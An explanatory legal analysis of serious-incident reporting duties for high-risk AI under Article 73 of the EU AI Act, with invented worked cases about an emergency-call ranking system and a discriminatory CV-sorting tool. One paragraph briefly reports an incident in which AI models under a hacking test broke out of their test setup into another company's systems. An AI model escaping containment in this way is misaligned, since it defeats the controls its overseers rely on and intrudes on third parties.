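# Serious incident reporting for high-risk AI under Article 73 of the EU AI Act

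## The duty to report: what it covers and when it starts

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules begin to apply in stages. Under Article 73, whoever supplies a high-risk AI system that has led to serious harm must tell a public authority within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, and then investigate.

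Most AI systems fall outside this duty. The Act regulates AI by level of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page illustrates with examples. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets transparency requirements for chatbots and deepfakes. It sets no requirements for systems below that level, which made up 85% of AI systems according to an estimate the Commission cites from the time of the original proposal. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the strictest requirements the Act sets for any permitted AI.

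An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists particular uses in eight sensitive areas, such as sorting CVs, marking exams or rating borrowers. A system used in one of these areas for an unlisted purpose does not qualify under Annex III. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product.

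The Act then divides responsibility between two parties. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it, for anything other than private purposes. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Article 73 puts the duty to report on the provider, although the deployer will often be the one who sees the harm. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act for systems on the market, in the country where the incident occurred. (For some systems it now goes to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission.)

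### Four kinds of harm

Everything turns on the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines. It means an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads ..." one of the following:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power network;
- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
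- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The best available help is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a non-binding draft from September 2025. Its examples are a misclassification, a marked drop in accuracy, some downtime and unexpected behaviour. Even ordinary failures like these can be serious incidents, depending on their consequences.

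The word "indirectly" matters because most high-risk systems advise people rather than act themselves. In one of the draft's examples of indirect harm, software misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the reading, and the wrong treatment injures the patient. The draft also defines serious harm to health broadly. Its definition, which the Commission adapted from guidance on medical devices, can include a hospital stay or a temporary impairment of a bodily function.

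Point (c) is the only one that doesn't include the word "serious". In its draft interpretation, the Commission limits point (c) to significant interference with rights on a large scale.

The time limits depend on which harm occurred. These are the limits in the current wording, which the European Commission's *Article 73* page reproduces as at 27 July 2026:

| What happened | Latest time for the report |
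|---|---|
| A serious incident with no shorter limit | 15 days |
| A person died | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A widespread infringement (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests across several member states) | 2 days |

The reporting deadlines are outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that has already linked its system to the harm must report immediately.

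### Near misses, and why they dropped out

The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, defined a serious incident more broadly than the final Act does, as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to death, to serious damage to health, property or the environment, or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition did not include breaches of fundamental rights, which were covered separately in Article 62, the forerunner of Article 73. Article 62 set a single limit of 15 days for all reports. The European Parliament proposed reducing this to 72 hours in its negotiating position of June 2023.

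The 2024 law kept 15 days as the default deadline and added the shorter limits for particular events. It also moved rights breaches into the definition of a serious incident. The largest change was the removal of "might have led or might lead" from that definition. If diagnostic software misses a tumour but a radiologist catches it, the 2021 wording would treat the error as a serious incident because it might have led to a death, but under the final wording the provider does not have to report it.

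The Commission's draft guidance quotes definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm of any size. A "serious AI incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that is only potentially harmful. In these terms, the 2021 proposal covered serious incidents and the more serious hazards, while the Act as adopted covers only serious incidents.

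The OECD's definition is close to the one in Article 3(49), but it lists labour rights, intellectual property and harm to communities, which Article 3(49) does not name. The OECD also requires a breach of rights to be serious, but point (c) does not, at least on its face.

The purpose of the duty to report is an argument against dropping near misses. The first aim the Commission gives in its draft guidance is an early warning system that lets authorities spot dangerous patterns. When an AI system misses a tumour, the defect is the same whether or not a radiologist catches it. An authority that hears only about the tumours nobody caught has to wait for someone to be hurt, and it will see fewer cases, so patterns will take longer to show. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses. In the United States, NASA runs a scheme through which pilots and controllers report close calls in confidence.

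The Act takes some account of near misses in a separate duty under Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that these reports are to include data on near misses connected with the incident. A near miss with no connected incident still does not have to be reported.

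That other duty had a prominent test in July 2026, when OpenAI was checking the hacking skills of some of its own models and they broke out of the test setup into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this event reportable but may not cover future ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take the same event as evidence that the law needs better requirements for sharing information. Article 73 would not have applied, because a model in an internal test is not a high-risk system on the market.

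The standard objection to covering events that only "might have led" to harm is that authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. In its draft guidance, the Commission describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter that spares authorities a flow of reports requiring no action from them. The Commission makes this point about minor breaches of rights, but it applies here too. The concern is real, because any system that classifies things routinely makes mistakes, and one can imagine how a large share of them "might have led" to harm. Each report also creates work, because the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission whether or not it acts. Many of the authorities also barely exist yet. When the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed the Act's progress in summer 2026 in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it counted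 only a handful of countries that had formally notified their contact points.

This reply seems strong against a design in which every provider must report every near miss to an enforcement body within days, but it is much weaker against others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries with recommendations for the United States, treats how far a risk has materialised and whether reporting is compulsory as separate design choices. A legislator can therefore require reports of actual harm and open a voluntary channel for the rest. The study also distinguishes systems run by a regulator from those run by a non-regulatory agency, and that difference matters under Article 73. The article does not stop a provider from reporting a near miss voluntarily, but few are likely to do so, because the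 report would go to the same authority that can order their product off the market, and the article offers no anonymity or protection in return.

### How bad is "serious"?

The duty excludes near misses and covers only "serious" incidents, but "serious" is vague. *AI Act Incident Notification*, an article written before the Act entered into force, raised the question of how anyone could assess that threshold uniformly. For harm to property and the environment, the draft guidance is the only official attempt so far to answer it.

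Under the draft's main test, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The repair bill and the loss in value are not decisive, but they should "in any case exceed 5%" of the purchase price. Exceeding 5% therefore seems to be necessary, but it is not sufficient. If a faulty AI safety component damages a lift that cost €100,000, harm of €4,000 is below the threshold. Harm of €10,000 is above it, but is serious only if the lift no longer works.

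A percentage threshold gives odd results for very expensive and very cheap property. Damage of €2 million to a building that cost €50 million is only 4%, which would put it below the minimum. A €60 suitcase crushed by lift doors is a total loss, so read literally, the test counts it as serious harm to property. A footnote in the draft tells readers to weigh the scale, scope and monetary value of any harm, which should exclude the suitcase. It is harder to see how the damage to the building could qualify, given the words "in any case".

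The Commission adds several factors largely unrelated to price: the property's cultural or historical significance, the effect on people's livelihood or quality of life, whether the damage is permanent, and any further effects on the surroundings. It is unclear how these factors relate to the 5% figure, for example when the damaged property is a medieval altarpiece that may have no purchase price.

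The environmental test has no number in it. Here the Commission borrows from two existing laws. The Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 treats harm to protected species and habitats, to water and to land as environmental damage. The Environmental Crime Directive of 2024 is about irreversible or long-lasting, widespread damage to significant ecosystems, protected habitats, air, soil or water. From the second of these the draft takes a checklist:

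- what condition the environment was in beforehand,
- how long the damage lasts,
- how far it extends,
- whether it is reversible.

The draft then gives two very general examples, contamination of environmental resources and disruption of natural ecosystems, and leaves a blank for more. The two directives serve different purposes, and the draft has no rule for choosing between them. Presumably something well short of a crime can still be a serious incident, since reports are meant to warn rather than punish, but a cautious provider would want the draft to say so explicitly.

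The final guidance may still be some time away. Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft and a reporting template nearly eight weeks late, on 26 September 2025. The consultation notice, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November, especially on the overlap with other reporting regimes. Later that month the European Commission still listed the guidance as in preparation. The Future of Privacy Forum's review found no final version the following summer, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The tests above are therefore the Commission's provisional view, and the final text may change any of them, including the 5% figure.

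### When the duty starts

The consultation notice also told providers that the rules would apply from August 2026. Whether they do has become a surprisingly awkward question.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the main obligations of providers and deployers. The legislators concluded that the rules for high-risk systems could not sensibly start on 2 August 2026, as planned, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

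Article 73 is in Chapter IX, not Chapter III, and the amendment did not postpone Chapter IX. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 therefore still applies, and the duty to report serious incidents has formally been in force since then.

Article 73 probably does not apply to any system in practice yet. It binds providers of "high-risk AI systems", and Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, determines which systems are high-risk. While the amendment was still a proposal, the European Commission explained in slides for a Council working group, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), that no AI system counts as high-risk as long as Section 1 does not apply. Duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply, but they "do not yet have practical effect" because nobody is subject to them.

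The slides are not law, and they use Article 86 as their example rather than Article 73. Article 86 covers a person's right to an explanation of a decision. But the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to Article 86, and the adopted amendment postpones the same three sections as the proposal did.

Under the binding text of Article 111(2), it would also be hard to find a provider who owes a report today, even if Article 6 already had some effect. As amended, Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators of systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Every system on sale in December 2026 was on the market before the rules start. Deployers' duty to tell the provider about a serious incident supports the same conclusion, because it is in Article 26, one of the postponed articles.

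For new systems, the realistic starting dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Older systems can stay exempt much longer because the exemption applies to the type and model rather than to each unit. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, a provider that lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

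Two hypothetical providers sell CV-sorting tools of equal quality. One makes its first sale in November 2027, the other in January 2028. Both are still selling in 2029, when both tools turn out to reject women on a large scale. The second provider has to report this, but the first doesn't if it has left its tool's design unchanged, even for a customer who bought the tool the week before. The cut-off gives providers a reason to get products onto the market early and then not to improve them very much.

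How often systems keep the exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change. Providers often update software, and they may retrain a model on new data without changing anything a customer would notice. Under the recital, a significant design change after the cut-off triggers all the obligations, including a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The recital has no test for whether updates like these are significant.

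The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. If the first of the two tools had been built for state employment offices, its exemption would end on that date, whereas the exemption for a tool sold to private employers has no end date.

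## A death after an emergency call is ranked too low: the procedure from start to finish

This case is invented. In January 2028, shortly after the rules for Annex III systems start to apply, a software company begins selling a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a use listed in point 5(d) of that annex. The company has 180 staff and a turnover of €40 million. Its system is not a medical device, no other EU law gives the company an equivalent duty to report, and a national authority supervises it rather than the AI Office. Thirty control rooms use the system, including some abroad and one that belongs to a public ambulance service.

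On the evening of Tuesday 7 March 2028, a 54-year-old woman calls the ambulance service with nausea and pain in her jaw. The software gives the call low priority and the dispatcher accepts the ranking. She collapses 25 minutes later. The ambulance arrives after 70 minutes, and the crew finds her dead of a heart attack. On Wednesday afternoon, a supervisor going through the night's calls notices that the service's old paper protocol would have required sending a crew at once.

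### The ambulance service's first day

The company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer, so the service has to act first. Under Article 26(5) (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The company sells directly from within the EU, so there is no importer or distributor to inform. In its draft guidance, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, so the service has until Thursday afternoon. It phones the company on Thursday morning.

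In the simplest case the order makes little difference, because the service does not have to wait for the company's answer before it phones the authority. The order matters more if the company assures the service that the software worked properly and the service then decides it has nothing to tell the authority.

Article 26(5) may also require the service to stop using the software. A deployer must suspend use when it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One heart attack ranked as minor seems reason enough, so the control room goes back to paper on Wednesday evening. Paper may well be worse than the software if the control room has cut staff since buying it, but the article makes no exception for this. The service must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

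If the service can't reach the company, Article 73 applies to the service "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). The draft treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, which is harsh on both the company and the service. If the ambulance service emailed a small company without weekend staff at six on a Friday evening, the service would become responsible for the report by six on Saturday. It could file a report easily, but it could hardly investigate or correct software it didn't write.

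Police forces also run control rooms. The duty to inform does not cover a law enforcement authority's "sensitive operational data", meaning data about preventing or prosecuting crime whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, but the authority must still report the incident itself. If the caller had been a protected witness, the police could leave out details that would expose the case, but not the fact that the software had misranked a call and someone had died.

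### Did the ranking cause the death?

A death is a serious incident only if the system "directly or indirectly" led to it. Under the European Commission's draft test, an incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. A correct ranking would have brought a crew with a defibrillator in about ten minutes, before the woman collapsed. She would probably have lived, so the low ranking counts as a cause. The dispatcher's part in the decision makes the link indirect, which is enough. In a very similar example from the draft, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot.

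The test is harder to apply if the woman had a torn aorta that would have killed her in any hospital. The ranking then seems not to have affected whether she died, but it may have affected when and where. A death at home on Tuesday and a death in intensive care on Wednesday are arguably different harms "in their concrete form", and on that view almost any delay in reaching a dying patient could meet the test. The draft doesn't address this.

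The company may reply that the dispatcher should have overridden the software. The draft excludes incidents caused by users' "unexpected errors", so the exclusion depends on which errors a provider should expect. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is difficult to call over-reliance unexpected when the law requires providers to plan for it. Typing mistakes at the end of a night shift are foreseeable too. The exclusion would fit better if staff had left the software in training mode and used it for real calls.

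The exclusion also has a weak legal basis, because the definition in Article 3(49) does not mention user error. The provider is the first to apply it, and would rather blame the dispatcher than the product. A provider that wrongly relies on the exclusion will have missed a deadline, so the safer course is to report the death and argue in the report that the exclusion applies.

The death would still be reportable even if the company's documentation accurately stated that the software ranks 1% of urgent calls too low. The company could argue that the software had not malfunctioned, since the draft describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as promised in the documentation. However, the definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning", and misclassification is among the draft's examples. Requiring a report seems right, since an authority that is never told of such cases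 cannot check the 1% figure.

If the woman had survived, the question would be whether she had suffered serious harm to her health. Besides hospital stays and impairments, the draft's list includes:

- life-threatening illness or injury,
- medical or surgical treatment needed to prevent such an illness or an impairment,
- chronic disease and serious psychological disease,
- foetal distress or death, and birth defects.

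Emergency calls easily meet the hospital criterion, because many people who need an ambulance end up in hospital however the software ranks them. The causation test therefore has to narrow the cases to those where the delay added harm, such as a longer stay or heart damage that a faster crew would have prevented.

### Ten days, counted from when?

The deadline for reporting a death is 10 days instead of the general 15, but the duty to report can arise much earlier. For most serious incidents, it arises once the provider has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. The threshold is lower for a death, where the report is due as soon as the provider or the deployer "suspects" a causal relationship, according to the text of Article 73(4) on the European Commission's page.

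On Friday 10 March, a company engineer replays the call and finds that a February update made the software give too little weight to jaw pain. The company now has far more than a suspicion and must report at once. Arguably, the supervisor's phone call on Thursday already triggered that duty. A provider that routinely waits the full ten days after a death will usually report late.

The ten-day limit still applies when the cause is unclear. It runs from the day the company becomes "aware of the serious incident", which presumably means the day it knows about the death and the system's possible part in it. Awareness can't require proof that the system was to blame, because a company with that proof would already have had to report immediately, and the ten-day limit would serve no purpose.

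*Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the general rules for counting time in EU law. Counting starts the day after the event and includes weekends, but a period of days that would end on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday runs until the end of the next working day. The supervisor recognised the problem on Wednesday 8 March, so Thursday is day one. Day ten is Saturday 18 March, which moves the deadline to Monday 20 March.

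This assumes that the supervisor's knowledge starts the clock for the company. Article 73(4) counts from the date on which "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, and those words allow two readings. On one, the clock starts when either of them knows. On the other, the deployer's awareness matters only when the deployer has to file the report itself because it can't reach the provider. The difference depends on how quickly the ambulance service passes on the news:

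| Service informs the company on | Last day if the service's awareness counts | Last day if only the company's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 March | Monday 20 March | Monday 20 March |
| Wednesday 15 March | Monday 20 March | Monday 27 March |
| Tuesday 21 March | Monday 20 March | Friday 31 March |

In the last row, the first reading would put the company in breach before it had heard of the death. The wording of Article 73(5) also favours the second reading. It allows "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" to submit an initial report, and the phrase can only refer there to a deployer that is doing the reporting. In its draft, the European Commission counts each of the three time limits from the provider's awareness, although it writes "provider/deployer" in a passage on infrastructure.

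The second reading seems better. The best argument for the first is that an early warning system shouldn't depend on how fast a deployer contacts its supplier, but the deployer has to alert the authority itself, so the warning should arrive either way. Until a court or the final guidance settles the matter, a careful provider will ask when its customer first knew and count from that date if it still can.

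The company can meet the deadline with an incomplete initial report. Article 73(5) allows this as long as a complete report follows, and sets no date for the second. The Commission's draft reporting template is meant for these submissions to the market surveillance authority, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), says the template is meant to ensure that authorities receive the correct minimum of information. On Friday afternoon the company sends what it knows about the call, the death, the ranking and the suspect update.

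### Fixing the software without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes.

By Friday afternoon the company has a patch ready, and 29 other control rooms are due to run the faulty update over the weekend. Taken literally, the ban doesn't stop the company from releasing the patch, because a patch is not an investigation. The European Commission reads the ban more broadly in its draft, which requires notice of any change that could hamper the authority's assessment. The factors to consider include software updates to the components involved, overwritten training data, and changes to log files or decision-making algorithms. On this reading,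 the company has to tell the authority about the patch before releasing it.

The company does not have to ask permission or wait for a reply, though. It can announce the patch in the same email as its initial report and release it a few minutes later. Article 20 also requires a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The conflict between preserving evidence and preventing a second death therefore mostly disappears, provided the company sends the email before releasing the patch.

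The ban protects the evidence less well. Once the company has informed the authority, nothing in Article 73(6) expressly obliges it to keep a working copy of the faulty version. The Act does require logs and technical documentation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats these as preconditions for reconstructing an incident, but also points out that the Act does not define a mechanism for attesting model versions, that is, for proving which version was running. If the company overwrites the February update, the authority may have to rely on the company's account of which version ranked the call. A sensible company would archive the old version before releasing the patch. Where a control room has a decent fallback, switching the software off is better still, because it removes the danger without changing the system.

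There is also some doubt about when the ban begins. Article 73(6) opens with "Following the reporting", so a company might claim that it can alter the system freely until it files its report. That reading would reward late reporting, and the sentence that contains the ban has no such limit.

The company must cooperate with the authority throughout. Under the draft, this includes responding within 24 hours. The authority can demand the logs, the documentation and the data used to train and test the system. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and if other checks have not been sufficient.

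### The authority's week

The authority received the initial report on Friday 10 March, so it has until Friday 17 March to take "appropriate measures". Article 73(8) refers to the measures in Article 19 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on checking products on the market. Under Article 19, when a product presents a serious risk, authorities must either prohibit its sale or, if nothing else will eliminate the risk, have it withdrawn or recalled. They decide whether the risk is serious based on the hazard and how likely it is to occur.

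In this case, the authority mainly needs to establish whether the patch works, because a recall is unnecessary if it does. A week is very little time to find out, particularly with an incomplete report, so the authority may reach only a provisional answer. It can continue under Article 79, which provides for a full evaluation of a system that presents a risk. If the authority then finds a breach, it must require the company to correct it within 15 working days at most.

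The authority must also notify the Commission immediately. Under Article 73(11), the notice follows the procedure in Article 20 of the 2019 regulation, which set up a rapid exchange system for dangerous products. Normally a national measure is entered in that system only if its reasons or effects reach beyond the country, but under the AI Act every serious incident must be entered. The company reports only where the incident occurred, so the authorities responsible for the control rooms abroad may depend on the Commission to pass on the warning. The draft's section on the Commission's role is still a single note about informing other authorities and an "Alert System".

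Article 73 doesn't specifically require the provider to report what its investigation found, so the authority may not learn the result. An incomplete initial report must be followed by a complete one, but the article doesn't define "complete", and the investigation comes after the report. A provider whose first report contained everything known at the time could argue that it doesn't have to file a second, even if it later discovers the cause.

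Other provisions partly fill this gap. If the provider knows that the system presents a risk, Article 20(2) requires it to investigate the causes and to tell the authority about the nature of any non-compliance and the corrective action. The authority can also use the provider's duty to cooperate to ask for the findings. The gap is widest when the provider concludes that its system complied with the Act and the authority doesn't ask for the findings.

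### What a missed report costs

The Act's list of fines does not make clear whether the company could have been fined if it had quietly patched the software and never reported the death. Article 99(4) provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of particular articles, but Article 73 is not among them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) nevertheless describes the time limits in Article 73 as "backed by administrative fines".

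There is an indirect route to a penalty, because the list includes providers' obligations under Article 16. That article requires a quality management system that complies with Article 17, which in turn requires procedures for reporting serious incidents. A company with no such procedures is clearly exposed, but it is less clear whether one that has good procedures and ignores them is too. An authority could argue that a quality management system must ensure compliance with the Act and that the company's system failed to do so. The company could answer that one lapse doesn't prove the system was missing or defective, and that courts should read penalties narrowly. In the 2026 amendment, the legislators allowed the AI Office to fine breaches "not listed in Article 99(4)", which suggests that they too saw the list as incomplete.

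If the indirect route fails, national law applies. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, so an unreported death should have consequences in every member state, though they may differ between countries. Even under Article 99(4), the maximum fine for this company would be €1.2 million, which is 3% of its €40 million turnover, because small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower of that percentage and €15 million.

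Article 99(4) lists deployers' obligations under Article 26, so an ambulance service that, as the deployer, fails to inform the provider or the authority falls directly under the EU-level fines. The same probably holds if it can't reach the provider and then fails to report in its place, since Article 26(5) imposes that task. The ambulance service would then be more plainly liable to a fine than the provider. A public ambulance service may still escape a fine, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, but that provision doesn't protect private services.

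## A hiring tool that discriminates in several countries: rights violations and the two-day deadline

A hypothetical software company in Austria starts selling a recruitment tool in February 2028. The tool scores CVs and forwards the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter, who never opens the rest. It marks applicants down for gaps in their employment, and more women than men have such gaps because they took parental leave. By mid-June, 100 employers in Czechia, Italy and Poland have run 20,000 applications through it, half of them from women. It has forwarded 30% of the men's CVs and 21% of the women's, although the two groups are equally qualified. At the men's rate, recruiters would have seen another 900 women's CVs.

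EU law bans sex discrimination in hiring, including indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. The ban binds the employers, so they have probably broken it without noticing. The company may still have to report, because under Article 3(49)(c) an incident is serious if it leads to an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, whoever commits it.

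### A threshold the Act doesn't state

Read literally, point (c) would make a single unlawful rejection reportable, but the European Commission's draft guidance would limit it to significant, large-scale interference with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. One of the draft's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender, so the Austrian tool almost certainly qualifies. But the draft gives no figure for "large scale", so a provider whose tool had wrongly rejected 30 women could not be sure whether it had to report them.

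The Commission's main argument is that Article 73 is about serious incidents, so point (c) must be read narrowly. Some limit seems necessary because data protection is a Charter right. Without a limit, it might count as a serious incident if a tool emailed one applicant's rejection letter to another.

But the legislators put the word "serious" in points (b) and (d), and in the part of point (a) about health, so its absence from point (c) looks deliberate. Using the word "serious" to narrow the definition of "serious incident" is also circular. The Commission ties its threshold to the phrase "intended to protect fundamental rights", which describes the kind of law broken, not the number of victims. Article 73(2) already accounts for severity by requiring providers to consider it in how quickly they report.

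The draft isn't consistent on this either. One of its examples of indirect causation is a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags a person as unreliable, and a lender then refuses that person a loan. One refused loan is not a large-scale interference with rights. The Commission may have meant the example only to illustrate causation, but the passage is about the harms in Article 3(49), and a refused loan could plausibly fall only under point (c).

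A filter makes sense, but requiring "large scale" in every case seems wrong. If a facial recognition system misidentifies one man and he spends three weeks in prison, the draft's threshold would apparently exclude the case because it affects only one person, even though a single death is always reportable. The Commission could require either a significant interference or a large scale, rather than both, which would cover the imprisonment and still exclude the misdirected letter.

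How providers group related harms also matters. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a comparison of the EU's and California's incident rules by Gomez and colleagues (2026), who found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the threshold. The Austrian tool has kept an average of nine women per employer from reaching a recruiter. If each employer's rejections count as a separate incident, perhaps none is large enough to report. It seems better to treat the shared defect as one incident, since the definition refers to the malfunctioning of an AI system rather than to individual decisions.

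### Counting the countries

The company would normally have up to 15 days to report, but a "widespread infringement" reduces the limit to two. The definition in Article 3(61), which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, requires an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests. It then contains two tests based on the number of member states:

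- **Test (a):** the people affected live in at least two member states other than the one where the act originated or took place, where the provider is located or, if a deployer commits the infringement, where that deployer is established.
- **Test (b):** the same operator commits the infringement in at least three member states at the same time, and the cases have common features, such as the same unlawful practice.

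If the company committed the infringement in Austria, the tests work out as follows:

| Where the affected women live | Test (a): two other countries | Test (b): three countries |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia, Italy and Poland (the actual case) | Met, with three | Met, with three |
| Austria, Italy and Poland | Met, with two | Met, with three |
| Italy and Poland | Met, with two | Not met, with two |
| Austria and Poland | Not met, with one | Not met, with two |

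The definition has neither "and" nor "or" between the tests, so it is unclear whether meeting one is enough. This makes no difference to the actual case, but it would if the affected women lived only in Italy and Poland. A very similar definition in the EU's 2017 regulation on consumer protection cooperation uses "or", so one test is probably enough.

It is harder to settle whether the company itself committed an infringement. If only the employers did, neither test is met, because a Polish employer that rejects women living in Poland affects nobody in another country, and 100 separate employers are not "the same operator". But the company has its own obligations. A recital in the European Union's 2026 amendment refers to providers' duty to establish practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that may lead to unlawful discrimination. A company that never checked how its tool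 treated career gaps has probably breached that duty. One that tested carefully and still missed the problem has a better defence, and might get the full 15 days to report. The two-day limit is more likely to apply under the Commission's draft, where "act or omission" includes any that is causally related to the system.

The harm must also affect "collective interests", which the Commission describes as interests that a group of people share. Its examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. Hiring isn't much like any of these, but women's interest in equal access to jobs fits the description.

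Test (a) depends on where the affected people live, not where the employers are. If a single employer in Vienna used the tool to reject women who live in Slovakia and Hungary, the infringement would affect people in two other member states, even though the company and its customer are both Austrian.

Under the Commission's draft, the two-day limit applies to a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. This reading seems right, because Article 73(3) sets the limit for "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 covers only serious incidents. The wording still leaves some doubt, since Article 73(3) refers to "a widespread infringement or a serious incident" affecting critical infrastructure, which could suggest that a widespread infringement need not be a serious incident.

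Some widespread infringements therefore never have to be reported. The definition includes infringements that are only "likely" to cause harm, so a biased tool could qualify before any employer has used it. No report would be due, because no serious incident would have occurred yet. The Commission's large-scale threshold also applies. If a tool rejected 20 women across four countries, the infringement might be widespread but too small to report.

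The company in this case has a serious incident and probably a widespread infringement, so it must report immediately, and within two days at most. The limit is shorter than the ten days for a death, presumably because authorities in several countries may need to act together. Under the EU's general rules on counting time, any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. If a company becomes aware on a Friday, the two-day limit therefore runs until the end of Tuesday, provided there are no public holidays.

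### When does a company know about a statistic?

A death happens on a particular day, but discrimination of this kind may only become visible gradually:

- In April, a woman in Kraków complains that the tool unfairly rejected her.
- On Monday 8 May, routine monitoring shows that the tool forwards fewer women than men.
- On Monday 19 June, an analyst compares equally qualified applicants and finds that the gap remains.
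- On Friday 7 July, the company's lawyers conclude that employers have broken equal-treatment law.

The two days start when the company becomes aware of the incident, but neither the Act nor the draft explains when a company counts as aware if the evidence is statistical.

The complaint in April is weak evidence of discrimination, because even a fair tool rejects most applicants. The raw gap in May could have an innocent explanation, such as fewer female applicants holding a required licence. But waiting for the lawyers would let the company decide when its deadline starts, and waiting for a court could take years.

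The two days seem best counted from 19 June, which would make Wednesday 21 June the last day for the report. By 19 June, the company has strong evidence of a disadvantage that qualifications do not explain. In discrimination cases, EU law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the facts raise a presumption of discrimination, and figures like these could well raise one. An employer might still be able to justify the criterion. But Article 73(2) makes a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link enough to trigger a report, and it would be odd to require certainty about the infringement itself. The company can explain the remaining doubt in an incomplete initial report.

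The employers are unlikely to find the problem first. At an average employer, the tool has forwarded 30 out of 100 men and 21 out of 100 women, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all 20,000 applications, the same gap could not be chance, but only the company can see all of them. Even the company can't identify the 900 additional women a fair system would have forwarded.

This gives providers a reason not to look for discrimination. A provider that never compares its tool's results for men and women may never become aware of the discrimination, in which case the deadline never starts. The main safeguard is Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. A comparison of results by sex would be an obvious addition.

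Checking for ethnic discrimination is harder because it may require sensitive personal data. The amendment's new Article 4a allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Providers may not share the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. A provider that fixes its tool quickly may therefore have to delete evidence that an authority later wants to examine.

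### Three authorities and the bodies that protect rights

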